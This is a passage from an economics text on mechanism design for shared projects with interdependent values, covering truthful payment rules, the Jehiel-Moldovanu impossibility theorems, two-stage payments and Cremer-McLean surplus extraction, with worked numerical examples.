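where v_i′ is the slope. The payment is whatever remains of the agent's expected benefit: t_i(s) = α(s)·v_i(s) − U_i(s).

These payments make truth optimal whenever α never falls. With true signal s_i, an agent who reports r instead loses

∫ [α(z) − α(r)]·v_i′(z) dz, with z running from r to s_i.

If r is below s_i, the integrand is zero or positive, so the loss is too. If r is above s_i, the integrand is zero or negative, but integrating from the higher limit to the lower one reverses the sign, so the loss is still zero or positive.

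For a rule that either builds the project or does not, the formula reduces to the price v_i(s_i*, s_−i). As with private values, an amount that depends only on the others' reports can be added or subtracted.

The formula also gives prices for lotteries. Suppose w = 0.5, s_2 = 0.6, and the designer builds with probability 1/2 when s_1 is between 0.2 and 0.6 and with certainty when s_1 is 0.6 or higher. The project is worth 0.5 to agent 1 at the first threshold and 0.9 at the second. Agent 1 therefore pays 1/2 · 0.5 = 0.25 for a probability of 1/2, and a further 1/2 · 0.9 = 0.45 for certainty, which makes 0.70 in total. With a signal of exactly 0.6, agent 1 has a net gain of 0.2 from either the lottery or certainty.

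The condition weakens slightly if an agent's signal sometimes has no effect on their value. Suppose each agent values a flood wall at the highest water level anyone has recorded, v_i = max(s_1, …, s_n). If a neighbour's reading is 0.7, agent 1's value is the same whether their own reading is 0.2 or 0.5, so the rule may give either reading the higher chance of building. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, prove for auctions with convex value functions that the chance of winning may fall within such a flat stretch, provided it never exceeds the chance at any signal above the stretch. Above the stretch, the chance must not fall as the signal rises. Their proof treats one agent at a time, so it also applies to a shared project.

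### When the efficient rule qualifies

The first best builds the project when the surplus, v_1(s) + … + v_n(s) − c, is at least zero. This rule satisfies the monotonicity condition if raising any one agent's signal never moves the surplus from zero or above to below zero, which is the single-crossing condition for a yes-or-no project. The surplus may still fall as a signal rises, for example from 5 to 3.

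Auctions need a stricter condition, called single crossing, because the designer must compare bidders. According to *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026), economists used single crossing to characterise the values for which a truthful auction can give the item to the bidder who values it most. In the version that Cohen and colleagues use, an agent's signal must affect that agent's own value at least as much as anyone else's.

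The running example satisfies this auction condition only if w is at most 1. With w = 2 and signals (0.8, 0.6), an item would be worth 2.0 to agent 1 and 2.2 to agent 2, so it should go to agent 2. If agent 1's signal were 0.5, the values would be 1.7 and 1.6, and the item should go to agent 1. Agent 1 would therefore lose the item by having a higher signal. With a shared project, a higher signal for agent 1 also raises agent 2's value, which strengthens the case for building, so the first best qualifies for every w.

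### When the payments cover the cost

In the running example the two pivotal payments add up to 2 − (1 − w)(s_1 + s_2), and the project costs 1 + w. Whenever the project goes ahead, the payments therefore fall short by

(1 − w)(s_1 + s_2 − 1).

The table shows the amounts at signals (0.8, 0.6).

| w | Cost | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Total | Total minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
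| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | +0.2 |

Each agent gains 0.4 in every row. The designer must leave agents a rent for the effect of their own signal on their own value, and w does not change that effect. Agent 1 earns no rent on the benefit from agent 2's signal, because the designer learns of that benefit from agent 2 and can charge agent 1 for all of it. As w grows, the project's surplus rises from 0.4 to 1.0, while the two rents together stay at 0.8.

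When w = 1, the project is worth s_1 + s_2 to each agent, and each pays 1, half the cost, regardless of the signals. Both agents therefore want to build exactly when s_1 + s_2 ≥ 1, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

Ex post participation prevents the designer from collecting more than these payments, because it requires U_i(0, s_−i) to be at least zero and the pivotal payments already set it to zero. The first best therefore loses money at every profile where s_1 + s_2 exceeds 1 if w is below 1, and never loses money if w is 1 or more. Correlation changes how often each profile occurs but not the sign of the balance, so under ex post incentives and participation the first best is affordable in this example exactly when w ≥ 1.

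When the signals are independent, the weaker interim constraints do not change this conclusion. An agent's expected gain must rise with its signal at a rate equal to the average of α·v_i′ over the other agent's signal. Under independence, the agent's own signal does not affect the probabilities used in this average, so expected rents are the same as under the ex post constraints. If the signals are also uniform, each agent's rent averages at least 1/6 and the surplus averages (1 + w)/6, which covers both rents only when w is at least 1. Correlation undermines this argument because agents with different signals then make different forecasts of the other agent's signal, and the designer can tie payments to those forecasts.

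The virtual values of the benchmark give the same answer. In the generalisation that Goyal and Narayanan use, the designer subtracts (1 − F_i)/f_i times the slope of v_i in agent i's own signal:

J_i(s) = v_i(s) − v_i′(s)·(1 − F_i(s_i))/f_i(s_i).

With uniform signals, person 1's virtual value is J_1 = s_1 + w·s_2 − (1 − s_1), and the sum of the two virtual values minus the cost is (2 + w)(s_1 + s_2) − (3 + w). When the first best is to build, s_1 + s_2 averages 4/3, so this difference averages (w − 1)/3, which is negative for every w below 1. For those values of w, the designer must give up some worthwhile projects, as in the benchmark.

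The threshold at w = 1 is specific to this example. Bergemann and Morris's public good has the same linear values for each unit, but the group can choose any quantity x at a cost of x²/2. If we apply the envelope formula to two agents and leave those with signal 0 no gain, payments exceed the cost by

(1 + γ)·[γ(s_1 + s_2)²/2 − s_1·s_2],

where γ plays the part of w. This amount is never negative if γ is at least 1/2. For independent uniform signals its average is zero or more once γ reaches 3/7, about 0.43, but if the two signals almost always agree, γ has to be close to 1/2. Correlation can therefore affect what is affordable even under ex post constraints.

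### A project that harms a neighbour

The first best can fail the monotonicity condition when one agent's good news is worse news for another. Consider an invented case in which agent 1 owns a quarry, agent 2 lives beside it, and a new road would cost 1. Only agent 1 knows how much quarry traffic the road would carry. The traffic is worth s_1 to agent 1 but harms agent 2 by twice as much:

v_1 = s_1, v_2 = s_2 + 1 − 2·s_1.

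The two values less the cost add up to s_2 − s_1, so the first best is to build when s_2 ≥ s_1. If agent 2's signal is 0.5, the road should be built when s_1 is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6. Agent 1 will accept the road in the first case only if its price is at most 0.4, and decline it in the second only if the price is at least 0.6, so no price achieves both. This problem arises even though agent 1 knows what the road is worth to them, because a higher s_1 raises that value but lowers the total surplus.

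If the signals are independent and uniform, the first best yields an average surplus of 1/6. Without budget or participation constraints, the best rule that permits truthful reporting ignores agent 1's report. For any fixed s_2, the surplus s_2 − s_1 falls as s_1 rises, but truthful reporting requires that the chance of building not fall. A rule that responds to s_1 can therefore only shift building towards cases with lower surplus. Given s_2 alone, the road's expected surplus is s_2 − 1/2, so the best rule builds when s_2 ≥ 1/2. It yields 1/8 on average, a quarter less than the first best.

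The best rule under interim incentive compatibility also earns 1/8. Under the first best, agent 1's chance of getting the road is 1 − s_1. This chance falls as the signal rises, so reporting truthfully is not optimal for agent 1 even on average.

Under the best rule, agent 1 makes no pivotal payment, because agent 1's report does not affect the decision and an owner with signal 0 would not pay for the road. When the road goes ahead, agent 2 pays 1.5 − 2·s_1, so agent 2 receives compensation if s_1 is above 0.75. On average, these payments cover only half of the road's cost.

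### Choosing among several projects

Cohen and colleagues extend the monotonicity condition to groups that choose among several projects. They call agent i's valuation decomposable if the value of project a has the form

v_i(a; s) = v̂_i(s)·h_i(a; s_−i) + g_i(a; s_−i).

Agent i's own signal enters only through v̂_i, which is the same for all projects. The others' signals determine h_i, which sets how strongly each project's value responds to v̂_i, and g_i, which is added to that value. A single yes-or-no project always fits this form, with h_i equal to 1 for building and 0 for not building.

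For decomposable valuations, Cohen and colleagues prove that a decision rule can be ex post incentive compatible with voluntary participation if and only if a rise in an agent's signal never moves the choice to a project whose value to that agent is less sensitive to the signal. With one project, this means that α never falls as an agent's signal rises.

Their town with a bridge, a library and a station meets the condition. If resident 2's signal is 1, the three projects are worth 3, s_1/2 + 1 and 2·s_1 to resident 1, and 1, s_1 + 1/2 and 0 to resident 2. The bridge has the highest total value until s_1 reaches 5/3, then the library until s_1 reaches 3, and then the station. The slopes of resident 1's values, 0, 1/2 and 2, increase in that same order. A designer can therefore charge resident 1 7/6 for the bridge, nothing for the library and 7/2 for the station. With s_1 = 2, resident 1 gains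 about 1.83 from the bridge, 2 from the library and 0.5 from the station, and so prefers the library, which is also efficient.

Cohen and colleagues leave out the projects' costs and assume that no value falls when anyone's signal rises, which excludes the quarry road. Under that assumption, the first best for a single project always qualifies, but the first best for a choice between two projects may not, even if neither harms anyone. Suppose a footpath is worth 1/2 + s_1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, while a drain is worth nothing to agent 1 and 2·s_1 to agent 2. The group should choose the footpath if s_1 is below 1/2 and the drain if s_1 is higher. But agent 1's preference for the footpath grows with s_1, so no payments can make agent 1 give up the footpath when the signal is high but keep it when the signal is low.

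Decomposable valuations are also the widest class for which comparing signals two at a time is enough to establish that truthful payments exist. Cohen and colleagues give an example outside this class, in which an agent values one project at s_1 + s_2 + s_3 and another at s_1·s_3³, where s_3 is the agent's own signal. If s_1 = 1, the first value responds more to s_3 when s_3 is below about 0.58, and the second responds more above that point, so the projects have no fixed order. For valuations outside the class, some decision rules pass every pairwise test but have no truthful payments. Each comparison between two signals limits the difference between two payments, and these limits can be inconsistent when combined along a chain of signals that returns to its starting point. The designer must then check that no such chain is inconsistent, a condition known as cycle monotonicity.

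## When the efficient decision cannot be made truthful

So far, each agent's private information has been a single number. But people may know both how much they would benefit from a project themselves and how good it is for everyone. A resident who has inspected the site of a flood wall may know how much their own house would gain and also how well the wall would hold. With interdependent values, this second piece of information is usually enough to make the first best incompatible with truthful reporting, even if good news for one agent is good news for all.

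### Two facts and one price

Suppose agent 1 knows a pair (a, b), where a measures personal taste and b measures the project's quality. Agent 2 knows s_2, the project costs 1, and the values are

v_1 = a + b, v_2 = s_2 + 2b.

The first best is to build when a + 3b + s_2 ≥ 1. The table shows three cases with s_2 = 0.2.

| Agent 1 knows | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Total | First best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
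| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Do not build |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Build |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Build |

The project is worth 0.6 to agent 1 with either (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6), but of the two, it should go ahead only with (0, 0.6). Under the ex post standard, agent 1 faces a single price, which can depend only on agent 2's report. At a price below 0.6, agent 1 wants the project with either pair, and at a price above 0.6, with neither. At exactly 0.6, agent 1 is indifferent and so willing to tell the truth, but the project should also go ahead with (0, 0.5). Agent 1 accepts it with (0, 0.5) only if the price is at most 0.5, and declines it with (0.6, 0) only if the price is at least 0.6, so no price works for all three pairs.

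Averaging over agent 2's signal does not help if that signal is independent of what agent 1 knows. If s_2 is uniform between 0 and 1, the project goes ahead under the first best with probability 0.4 when agent 1 knows (0.4, 0) and 0.9 when agent 1 knows (0, 0.3). Agent 1 would therefore be less likely to get the project when it is worth 0.4 to them than when it is worth 0.3, and no payments can make truthful reporting optimal under such a rule.

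The designer cannot avoid the problem by treating the pair as one number, for example by alternating the digits of a and b. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, notes that such a code loses no information, but that values no longer rise steadily or continuously with the coded number. The monotonicity condition of the previous section therefore no longer applies.

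The designer can still learn the sum a + b, because that is what the project is worth to agent 1. Suppose a, b and s_2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Given their sum, a and b have the same expected value, so the expected total value is 2(a + b) + s_2. If we ignore budgets and participation, the best truthful rule, under either the interim or the ex post standard, is to build when 2(a + b) + s_2 ≥ 1. With s_2 = 0.2, this rule wrongly builds at (a, b) = (0.6, 0), which loses 0.2, and wrongly rejects at (0, 0.3), where building would yield 0.1. Building regardless of the signals yields an average surplus of 3/2. The first best adds 1/72 and the best truthful rule adds 1/96, so requiring truthful reports eliminates a quarter of the gain from using the agents' information.

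### The general result for independent signals

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show how general the problem is. In their model, any number of agents choose among finitely many alternatives, each value is a weighted sum of signals, and payoffs are linear in money. Signals are independent across agents, but the components of one agent's signal may be correlated. The mechanism only has to be efficient and interim incentive compatible; it may run any deficit and force agents to take part.

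*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, a survey by Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), gives two conditions that together make this impossible. First, one part of an agent's signal affects the agent's own value for some alternative, and a separate part affects only another agent's value for it. Second, for a whole range of that agent's signals, the others' signals determine whether this alternative or another is efficient. The example meets both conditions if we describe agent 1's information as the pair (x, b), where x = a + b. The project is then worth x to agent 1, and b affects only agent 2's value.

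In the 1999 working paper that preceded the article, Jehiel and Moldovanu apply this change of variables to an example that goes back to Eric Maskin, and observe that efficiency fails no matter how little one agent's value depends on another's signal. The theorem rules out exact efficiency but sets no lower limit on the loss, which can be tiny. If quality adds 0.1·b to agent 2's value instead of 2b, the best truthful rule loses only about 0.2 per cent of the gain from using the agents' information.

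The first best can also fail when agents care about everything they know. Suppose a group must choose between a footpath and a drain, and agent 1 has inspected both sites and knows their qualities, f and d. The footpath is worth f to each agent. The drain is worth d to agent 1 and 3d + 0.5 to agent 2, where the 0.5 comes from agent 2's own information. If f = 0.62 and d = 0.2, the footpath is worth 1.24 in total and the drain 1.3, so the group should choose the drain. If f = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so the group should choose the footpath. But agent 1 prefers the footpath by 0.42 in the first case, where the group should choose the drain, and by only 0.40 in the second, where it should choose the footpath.

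To find the condition that efficiency must satisfy, let V(f, d) be agent 1's expected payoff from reporting truthfully and P(f, d) the probability that the group chooses the footpath. By the envelope argument of the previous section, V rises with f at the rate P and with d at the rate 1 − P. For any smooth function of two variables, the slope in f changes with d at the same rate as the slope in d changes with f. Therefore

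∂P/∂d = −∂P/∂f,

which means that P can depend only on the difference f − d. The efficient choice depends on 2f − 4d.

The general requirement, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call a congruence condition, applies when each agent has a separate signal about each alternative. For any two alternatives k and l that might both be chosen,

a_k / a_l = A_k / A_l,

where a_k is the amount that one unit of the agent's signal about k adds to the agent's own value, and A_k is the amount it adds to the sum of all values. In the example the left side is 1/1 and the right side is 2/4. The condition holds if values are private, or if each signal affects everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence. With one-dimensional signals, by contrast, efficiency requires only inequalities, which many value functions satisfy.

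For a yes-or-no project, the designer can work out in advance which signals a truthful mechanism must treat alike, such as all pairs with the same a + b. With three or more alternatives this is usually impossible, because the signals that must be treated alike depend on the rule. The survey lists finding the second-best mechanism in such settings as an open problem.

### Why the ex post standard may leave only constant rules

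Requiring ex post incentive compatibility may mean giving up much more than efficiency. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, prove that with multidimensional signals and generic interdependent values, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible are constant, so the group makes the same choice whatever anyone reports. "Generic" means that the result holds for all value functions outside an exceptional set, much as two real numbers drawn at random are almost never equal. The version in the survey requires two agents to have signals with at least two dimensions each.

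The argument is simplest with two agents. Agent 1 wants the project if v_1(s) is at least a price p_1(s_2), and agent 2 wants it if v_2(s) is at least p_2(s_1). Since there is only one decision, they must agree at every profile s, so whenever one agent is indifferent, the other must be too.

Fix agent 1's signal and consider all the signals of agent 2 that leave both agents indifferent. If a small change in agent 1's signal, such as slightly more taste and slightly less quality, leaves agent 1 indifferent, it must also leave agent 2 indifferent. The designer can adjust agent 2's price based on agent 1's report but not on agent 2's own. The same adjustment must therefore work for all these signals of agent 2, which is impossible for most value functions. This problem does not arise when signals are one-dimensional, because any change in agent 1's signal then changes agent 1's preference.

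A hypothetical flood wall shows how fragile the exceptions can be. Resident i knows a_i, the value of their property, and b_i, a reading of the flood risk, and the wall is worth v_i = a_i·(b_1 + b_2) to them. The designer builds when a_1·a_2·(b_1 + b_2) ≥ 0.3, and then charges resident 1 0.3/a_2 and resident 2 0.3/a_1. Resident 1 wants the wall at that price when a_1·(b_1 + b_2) ≥ 0.3/a_2, which is equivalent to the designer's condition, and the same holds for resident 2. Truthful reporting is therefore ex post incentive compatible, and the decision depends on all four numbers.

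This rule is far from efficient. It rejects a wall worth 0.2 and 2.0 to the two residents when their properties are worth 0.1 and 1, but accepts one worth 0.6 to each when both properties are worth 0.6. It also requires the two residents to agree exactly about the risk. If each gives the other's reading half the weight of their own, so that v_1 = a_1·(b_1 + b_2/2) and v_2 = a_2·(b_2 + b_1/2), prices that vary smoothly with the reports can keep them in agreement only if the decision is constant.

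### Values that escape the second theorem

The most useful exception is separable values, where an agent's own signal adds the same amount to their value whatever the others know:

v_i(s) = f_i(s_i) + h_i(s_−i).

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2008), in *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials*, explain how to make truthful reporting optimal in this case. The designer charges agent i the full h_i(s_−i) if the project goes ahead, which leaves a problem with private values f_i. A rule that builds the project when a weighted sum of the f_i reaches a fixed level is then ex post incentive compatible, however many dimensions the signals have.

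The example of taste and quality is separable, with f_1 = a + b, f_2 = s_2 and h_2 = 2b. The best truthful rule gives f_1 a weight of 2 and f_2 a weight of 1. Suppose agent 1 knows (0.1, 0.3) and s_2 = 0.4. The weighted sum is 1.2, so the project goes ahead. It is worth 0.4 to agent 1, who pays 0.3, the lowest value of a + b at which it would still go ahead. It is worth 1.0 to agent 2, who pays 0.6 for quality plus a pivotal signal of 0.2. Agent 1's payoff would stay the same if they reported a higher a and a lower b with the same sum, so they are indifferent between this and reporting truthfully. Separability makes truthful reporting possible, but it doesn't achieve the first best, which depends on a and b separately.

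For separable values and at least three alternatives, Jehiel and colleagues also prove a converse. If the f_i can take every combination of real values, any deterministic rule that is ex post incentive compatible and sometimes chooses each alternative must maximise a weighted sum of the f_i plus a constant for each alternative. A yes-or-no project allows more rules. The theorem also does not apply to a wider class of values, in which each agent's value, after rescaling, consists of a function of all signals that is the same for everyone and a part that depends only on the others' signals. The designer can then base the decision on the shared function.

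Another exception arises when only one agent has a multidimensional signal. Non-constant rules are then possible for many value functions, though the efficient rule usually still fails. Bikhchandani stresses that the theorem also assumes at least two agents who care about the difference between any two outcomes. This assumption fails in an auction where bidders care only about what they themselves receive, since a losing bidder does not mind whether a rival wins or the seller keeps the object. His auction for multidimensional signals relies on this indifference and leaves the object unsold when the two highest values are close. This second exception does not apply to a flood wall, because everyone nearby cares whether it is built.

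The designer can also relax the ex post standard. In *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007) require each agent's strategy to be optimal given only the information that the mechanism reveals, and they give an example where this weaker standard can be met but the ex post standard cannot. In their survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu conclude that the 2006 theorem casts serious doubt on the ex post standard as a form of robustness. That seems right where people's information interacts in complicated ways, but for many projects a sum of personal benefits and shared evidence may approximate people's values reasonably well, so the standard is still usable there.

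### Paying after the value is known

Both theorems assume that payments depend only on what agents report before the decision. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that efficiency becomes possible if the designer can delay payments. Agents first report their signals, and the designer makes the efficient decision. They then observe what the outcome is worth to them and report that value, and payments are made only after this second report.

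In a simple version for two agents, each agent pays the cost minus the value that the other reports at the end, and nobody pays if the project does not go ahead. Suppose again that s_2 = 0.2. If agent 1 knows (0.6, 0) but claims (0, 0.6), the designer builds. Agent 2 then finds that the project is worth 0.2 to them instead of the expected 1.4, so agent 1 pays 0.8 for a project worth 0.6 to agent 1. If agent 1 instead knows (0, 0.6) and says so, agent 2 reports 1.4, and agent 1 receives 0.4 plus a project worth 0.6. In both cases agent 1's payoff equals the total surplus, −0.2 or 1.0, so agent 1 wants the efficient decision. The scheme works because quality affects agent 2's experience, even though it has no separate effect on agent 1's.

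Since each agent gains the whole surplus, this simple version needs outside money. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) report that, in a model of trade with independent signals, Mezzetti's generalised mechanism is efficient, balances the budget exactly and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium in both stages. In a follow-up, Mezzetti (2009) gives conditions under which an uninformed seller can use two rounds of reports to extract all or virtually all of the buyers' surplus.

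One of Jehiel and Moldovanu's two objections is that agents have no stake in their last report. Agent 2's final report changes only agent 1's payment, so agent 2 is indifferent between reporting 1.4 and 0.2, and a small favour from agent 1 could decide which one agent 2 reports. Under the Clarke tax with private values, by contrast, a lie can change the decision in a way that leaves the liar worse off. Fining agent 2 for contradicting the first round of reports would not help, because if agent 1 had lied, agent 2 would have to confirm the lie to avoid the fine.

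The other objection is that values may take a long time to emerge. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of a used-car buyer who settles the price after driving the car for a year. The buyer's assessment may be noisy, subjective or hard to verify, and it may depend on how the buyer treated the car. Residents might not learn what a flood wall is worth until a flood comes, which could take decades.

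Both objections are weaker if the designer can measure benefits directly, for instance by counting vehicles on a bridge. Noise alone does not distort the incentives of risk-neutral agents if the errors average to zero, because each payment changes one for one with the measured value. But if participants can manipulate the measurement, the original problem returns.

### Guarantees for a choice among several projects

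As the previous section showed, the first best can fail when there are several projects to choose from, even if signals are one-dimensional. Cohen and colleagues therefore ask what fraction of the highest possible total value a mechanism can guarantee for every profile of signals when truthful reporting must be ex post incentive compatible and participation must be voluntary.

A truthful deterministic mechanism may not guarantee any positive fraction of the maximum total value. Suppose agent 1's signal s_1 is 0 or 1, a footpath is worth 1 + s_1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and a drain is worth 100·s_1 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1. The group should choose the footpath if s_1 = 0 and the drain if s_1 = 1, but agent 1's preference for the footpath grows with the signal. A truthful deterministic mechanism must therefore choose either the drain at 0, where it is worth nothing, or the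 footpath at 1, where it is worth 2 and the drain is worth 100. In the second case, replacing 100 with a larger number makes the fraction as small as we like.

Choosing one of m projects at random, without asking anyone anything, guarantees 1/m of the highest total value on average. A universally truthful mechanism draws at random from a set of deterministic mechanisms that are each truthful. In the example, each of these deterministic mechanisms does badly at one signal or the other, and the best mixture guarantees only about 0.505 of the highest total value.

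Cohen and colleagues prove that this failure persists under submodularity over signals, an assumption that is enough for a constant guarantee in auctions. It requires that a given rise in one signal add no more to a value when the other signals are higher. The sum s_1 + s_2 and the maximum of s_1 and s_2 satisfy it, but the product s_1·s_2 does not. Even if values are also separable, in some cases with m projects no universally truthful mechanism guarantees more than 1/m. The footpath and the drain satisfy both assumptions. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the general bound also holds for mechanisms that are truthful only on average over their own random draws.

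The prospects improve if the group can keep people from using a project, such as a swimming pool or a private library. For these excludable projects, Cohen and colleagues adapt an auction mechanism by Eden and colleagues to obtain a guarantee of 1/4 for any number of projects. The guarantee holds if values are separable and submodular over signals.

The designer flips a fair coin for each agent to decide whether to include them. Excluded agents cannot use the chosen project and pay nothing, so they have no reason to misreport. The designer estimates each included agent's value from that agent's own signal and the signals of the excluded agents, setting all other signals to zero, and chooses the project with the highest total estimated value for the included agents. An included agent's report therefore affects only the estimate of their own value, as it would with private values. Truthful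 reporting is optimal when each included agent makes a payment like the Clarke tax, plus a charge for any benefit they get from the signals that were set to zero.

The 1/4 comes from multiplying two factors of 1/2. Each agent is included with probability 1/2, and the estimate of an included agent's value uses each other agent's signal with probability 1/2, which under submodularity captures at least half of the true value on average. Suppose a pool is worth s_1 + s_2 + s_3 to agent 1 and the signals are 3, 4 and 2. The true value is 9, and the estimate when agent 1 is included averages 3 + 4/2 + 2/2 = 6. Agents who are not included must be barred from using the project, because otherwise they would have a reason to influence the choice. If the designer ignored agent 1's benefit but left the footpath open to them, agent 1 would hide the evidence in favour of the drain.

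Because these guarantees ignore costs and budgets, they may be of little use for expensive projects. If the best project is worth 12 and costs 10, a mechanism that secures a value of only 3 falls 7 short of the cost.

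## Correlated signals: payments that depend on what others report

When signals are correlated, agents with different signals forecast the others' reports differently. The designer can therefore charge a fee that depends on those reports, so that some agents expect to pay and others expect to pay nothing on average. Such fees can recover information rents without giving anyone a reason to lie. In theory, they make the first best affordable for almost any pattern of correlation, as long as agents only need to be protected from losses in expectation, not from every possible loss.

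### A project that falls 0.14 short

Suppose each of two agents has a low signal (0) or a high signal (1) with equal probability, and the two signals match with probability q = 0.8. The project costs 1.4 and is worth v_i = s_i + 0.5·s_j to agent i, where s_i is the agent's own signal and s_j is the other agent's.

| Signals | Probability | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Total minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
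| Both high | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Only agent 1 high | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only agent 2 high | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Both low | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

The first best is to build if anyone has a high signal. The expected surplus is then 0.4·1.6 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.66, and the expected cost is 0.6·1.4 = 0.84.

Under ex post incentives and participation, the designer cannot collect that much. If agent 2 reports a high signal, the project goes ahead whatever agent 1 reports, so agent 1's payment cannot depend on its own report. The project is then worth only 0.5 to agent 1 if its signal is low, so the designer can charge it at most 0.5. If agent 2 reports a low signal, the project goes ahead only if agent 1 reports a high one, so the designer can charge agent 1 the full value of 1 for a high report and nothing for a low one. The same limits apply to agent 2, so the designer collects at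 most 1.0 when both signals are high and 1.5 when only one is. Expected revenue is therefore at most 0.4·1.0 + 0.2·1.5 = 0.70, which is 0.14 less than the expected cost.

The missing money goes to high agents as rent. A high agent faces another high agent with probability 0.8 and then pays 0.5 for a project they value at 1.5, a gain of 1. A high agent's expected rent is therefore 0.8, while a low agent's is zero.

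### A fee on the other agent's report

Now let each agent also pay z_H if the other reports a high signal and z_L if the other reports a low one. To recover the whole rent, the designer needs a high agent to expect a fee of q and a low agent to expect a fee of zero:

q·z_H + (1 − q)·z_L = q,

(1 − q)·z_H + q·z_L = 0.

The solution is z_H = q²/(2q − 1) and z_L = −q(1 − q)/(2q − 1). With q = 0.8, each agent pays about 1.07 if the other is high and receives about 0.27 if the other is low.

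| Agent | Other agent | Payoff before the fee | Fee | Payoff after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1.00 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| High | Low | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1.07 | −1.07 |
| Low | Low | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

A high agent expects the first outcome with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, which average to zero. A low agent expects the third with probability 0.2 and the fourth with probability 0.8, which also average to zero. Agents cannot change the fee by changing their own report, so truthful reporting remains ex post incentive compatible. Truthful reporting is also a dominant strategy here, because a high agent's value (1 or 1.5) is never below the price of 1, while a low agent's value (0 or 0.5) always is.

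Payments now average 1.50, so the designer covers the cost and collects the entire surplus of 0.66. Economists call this full surplus extraction. A profit-seeking seller would want to keep the surplus, but a town council can return it by promising each agent 0.33 in advance, whatever anyone reports. Incentives stay the same, and each agent expects to gain 0.33. The council still needs reserves because it pays out money when both agents are low, and covering the cost exactly in every case is harder.

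Under this solution, a low agent who faces a high one loses 1.07, or 0.74 after the rebate. Ex post participation forbids any such loss, and this constraint, not ex post incentive compatibility, blocks the first best. Suppose we keep ex post participation but require truth-telling to be optimal only on average. A low agent still pays at most 0.5 when the other is high and nothing when the other is low, or at most 0.1 on average. A high agent who pretended to be low would pay at most 0.8·0.5 = 0.4 on average and, with probability 0.2, lose a project worth 1. A truthful high agent will therefore pay at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Since each agent is equally likely to be high or low, the two together pay at most 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70 on average, as before.

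Stronger correlation increases the shortfall under ex post participation. The shortfall is 0.3q − 0.1, which rises from 0.05 when the signals are independent to 0.2 when they always match, because both agents are then high more often, and two high agents together pay too little. Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, find a similar limit when a principal contracts with one agent and a signal is correlated with the agent's private information. The constraint that the agent never makes a loss always binds, however informative the signal is. If the contract only has to avoid negative transfers to the agent, the first best is possible when the signal is responsive enough.

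Payments that depend on others' reports can also work without interdependent values. In *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, Neeman (2004) gives an example with private values in which two agents each value a project at 0 or 1 and the cost is between 2/3 and 1. The first best is unattainable if signals are independent. If each agent believes that the other's signal matches their own with probability 2/3, charging each a fee that depends on the other's report makes the first best attainable in dominant strategies.

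Extracting the surplus this way requires agents to commit before they learn one another's signals, since an agent with a low signal who knew that the other's was high would refuse to join. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) considers a related case, in which the designer holds statistical information about the agents. It proves that, under private values, a calibration requirement pushes the designer towards full transparency and rules out this way of extracting the surplus.

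### Which beliefs make this possible

Jacques Cremer and Richard McLean proved the general results. In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985), they let buyers' values depend on one another's information and gave sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus in what they called an "ex post Nash" equilibrium, which corresponds to ex post incentive compatibility. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they characterised exactly when full extraction is possible in auctions, both with dominant strategies and under the interim standard.

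Suppose an agent has finitely many possible signals. For each signal k, let p_k list the probabilities that an agent with signal k assigns to the combinations of the others' signals. In the example, p_k is (0.8, 0.2) for a high agent and (0.2, 0.8) for a low one. Let R(k) be the rent that an agent with signal k expects before any fee.

If the fee may depend only on the others' reports, the designer needs a single fee schedule z whose expected value p_k·z equals the rent R(k) at every signal k. This gives one linear equation per signal, and the equations have a solution for every list of rents exactly when the vectors p_k are linearly independent, meaning that no p_k is a weighted sum of the others, even if weights can be negative. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014) explain in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* that, under this condition, Cremer and McLean's auction extracts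 the full surplus in dominant strategies with interim participation. The auction is a second-price auction followed by a fee of this kind.

A weaker condition is enough if truthful reporting only has to be optimal on average. The designer can then offer a menu of fee schedules and let each agent choose one, so the fee also depends on what that agent reveals. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, give the exact condition that no p_k is a weighted average of the beliefs at the agent's other signals. Equivalently, each p_k must lie outside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex set that contains them.

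The two conditions coincide for up to three signals, because if three different points lie on a line, one of them is between the other two. They can differ when there are four. Suppose the other agent has three possible signals and the four beliefs are

A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), C = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), D = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

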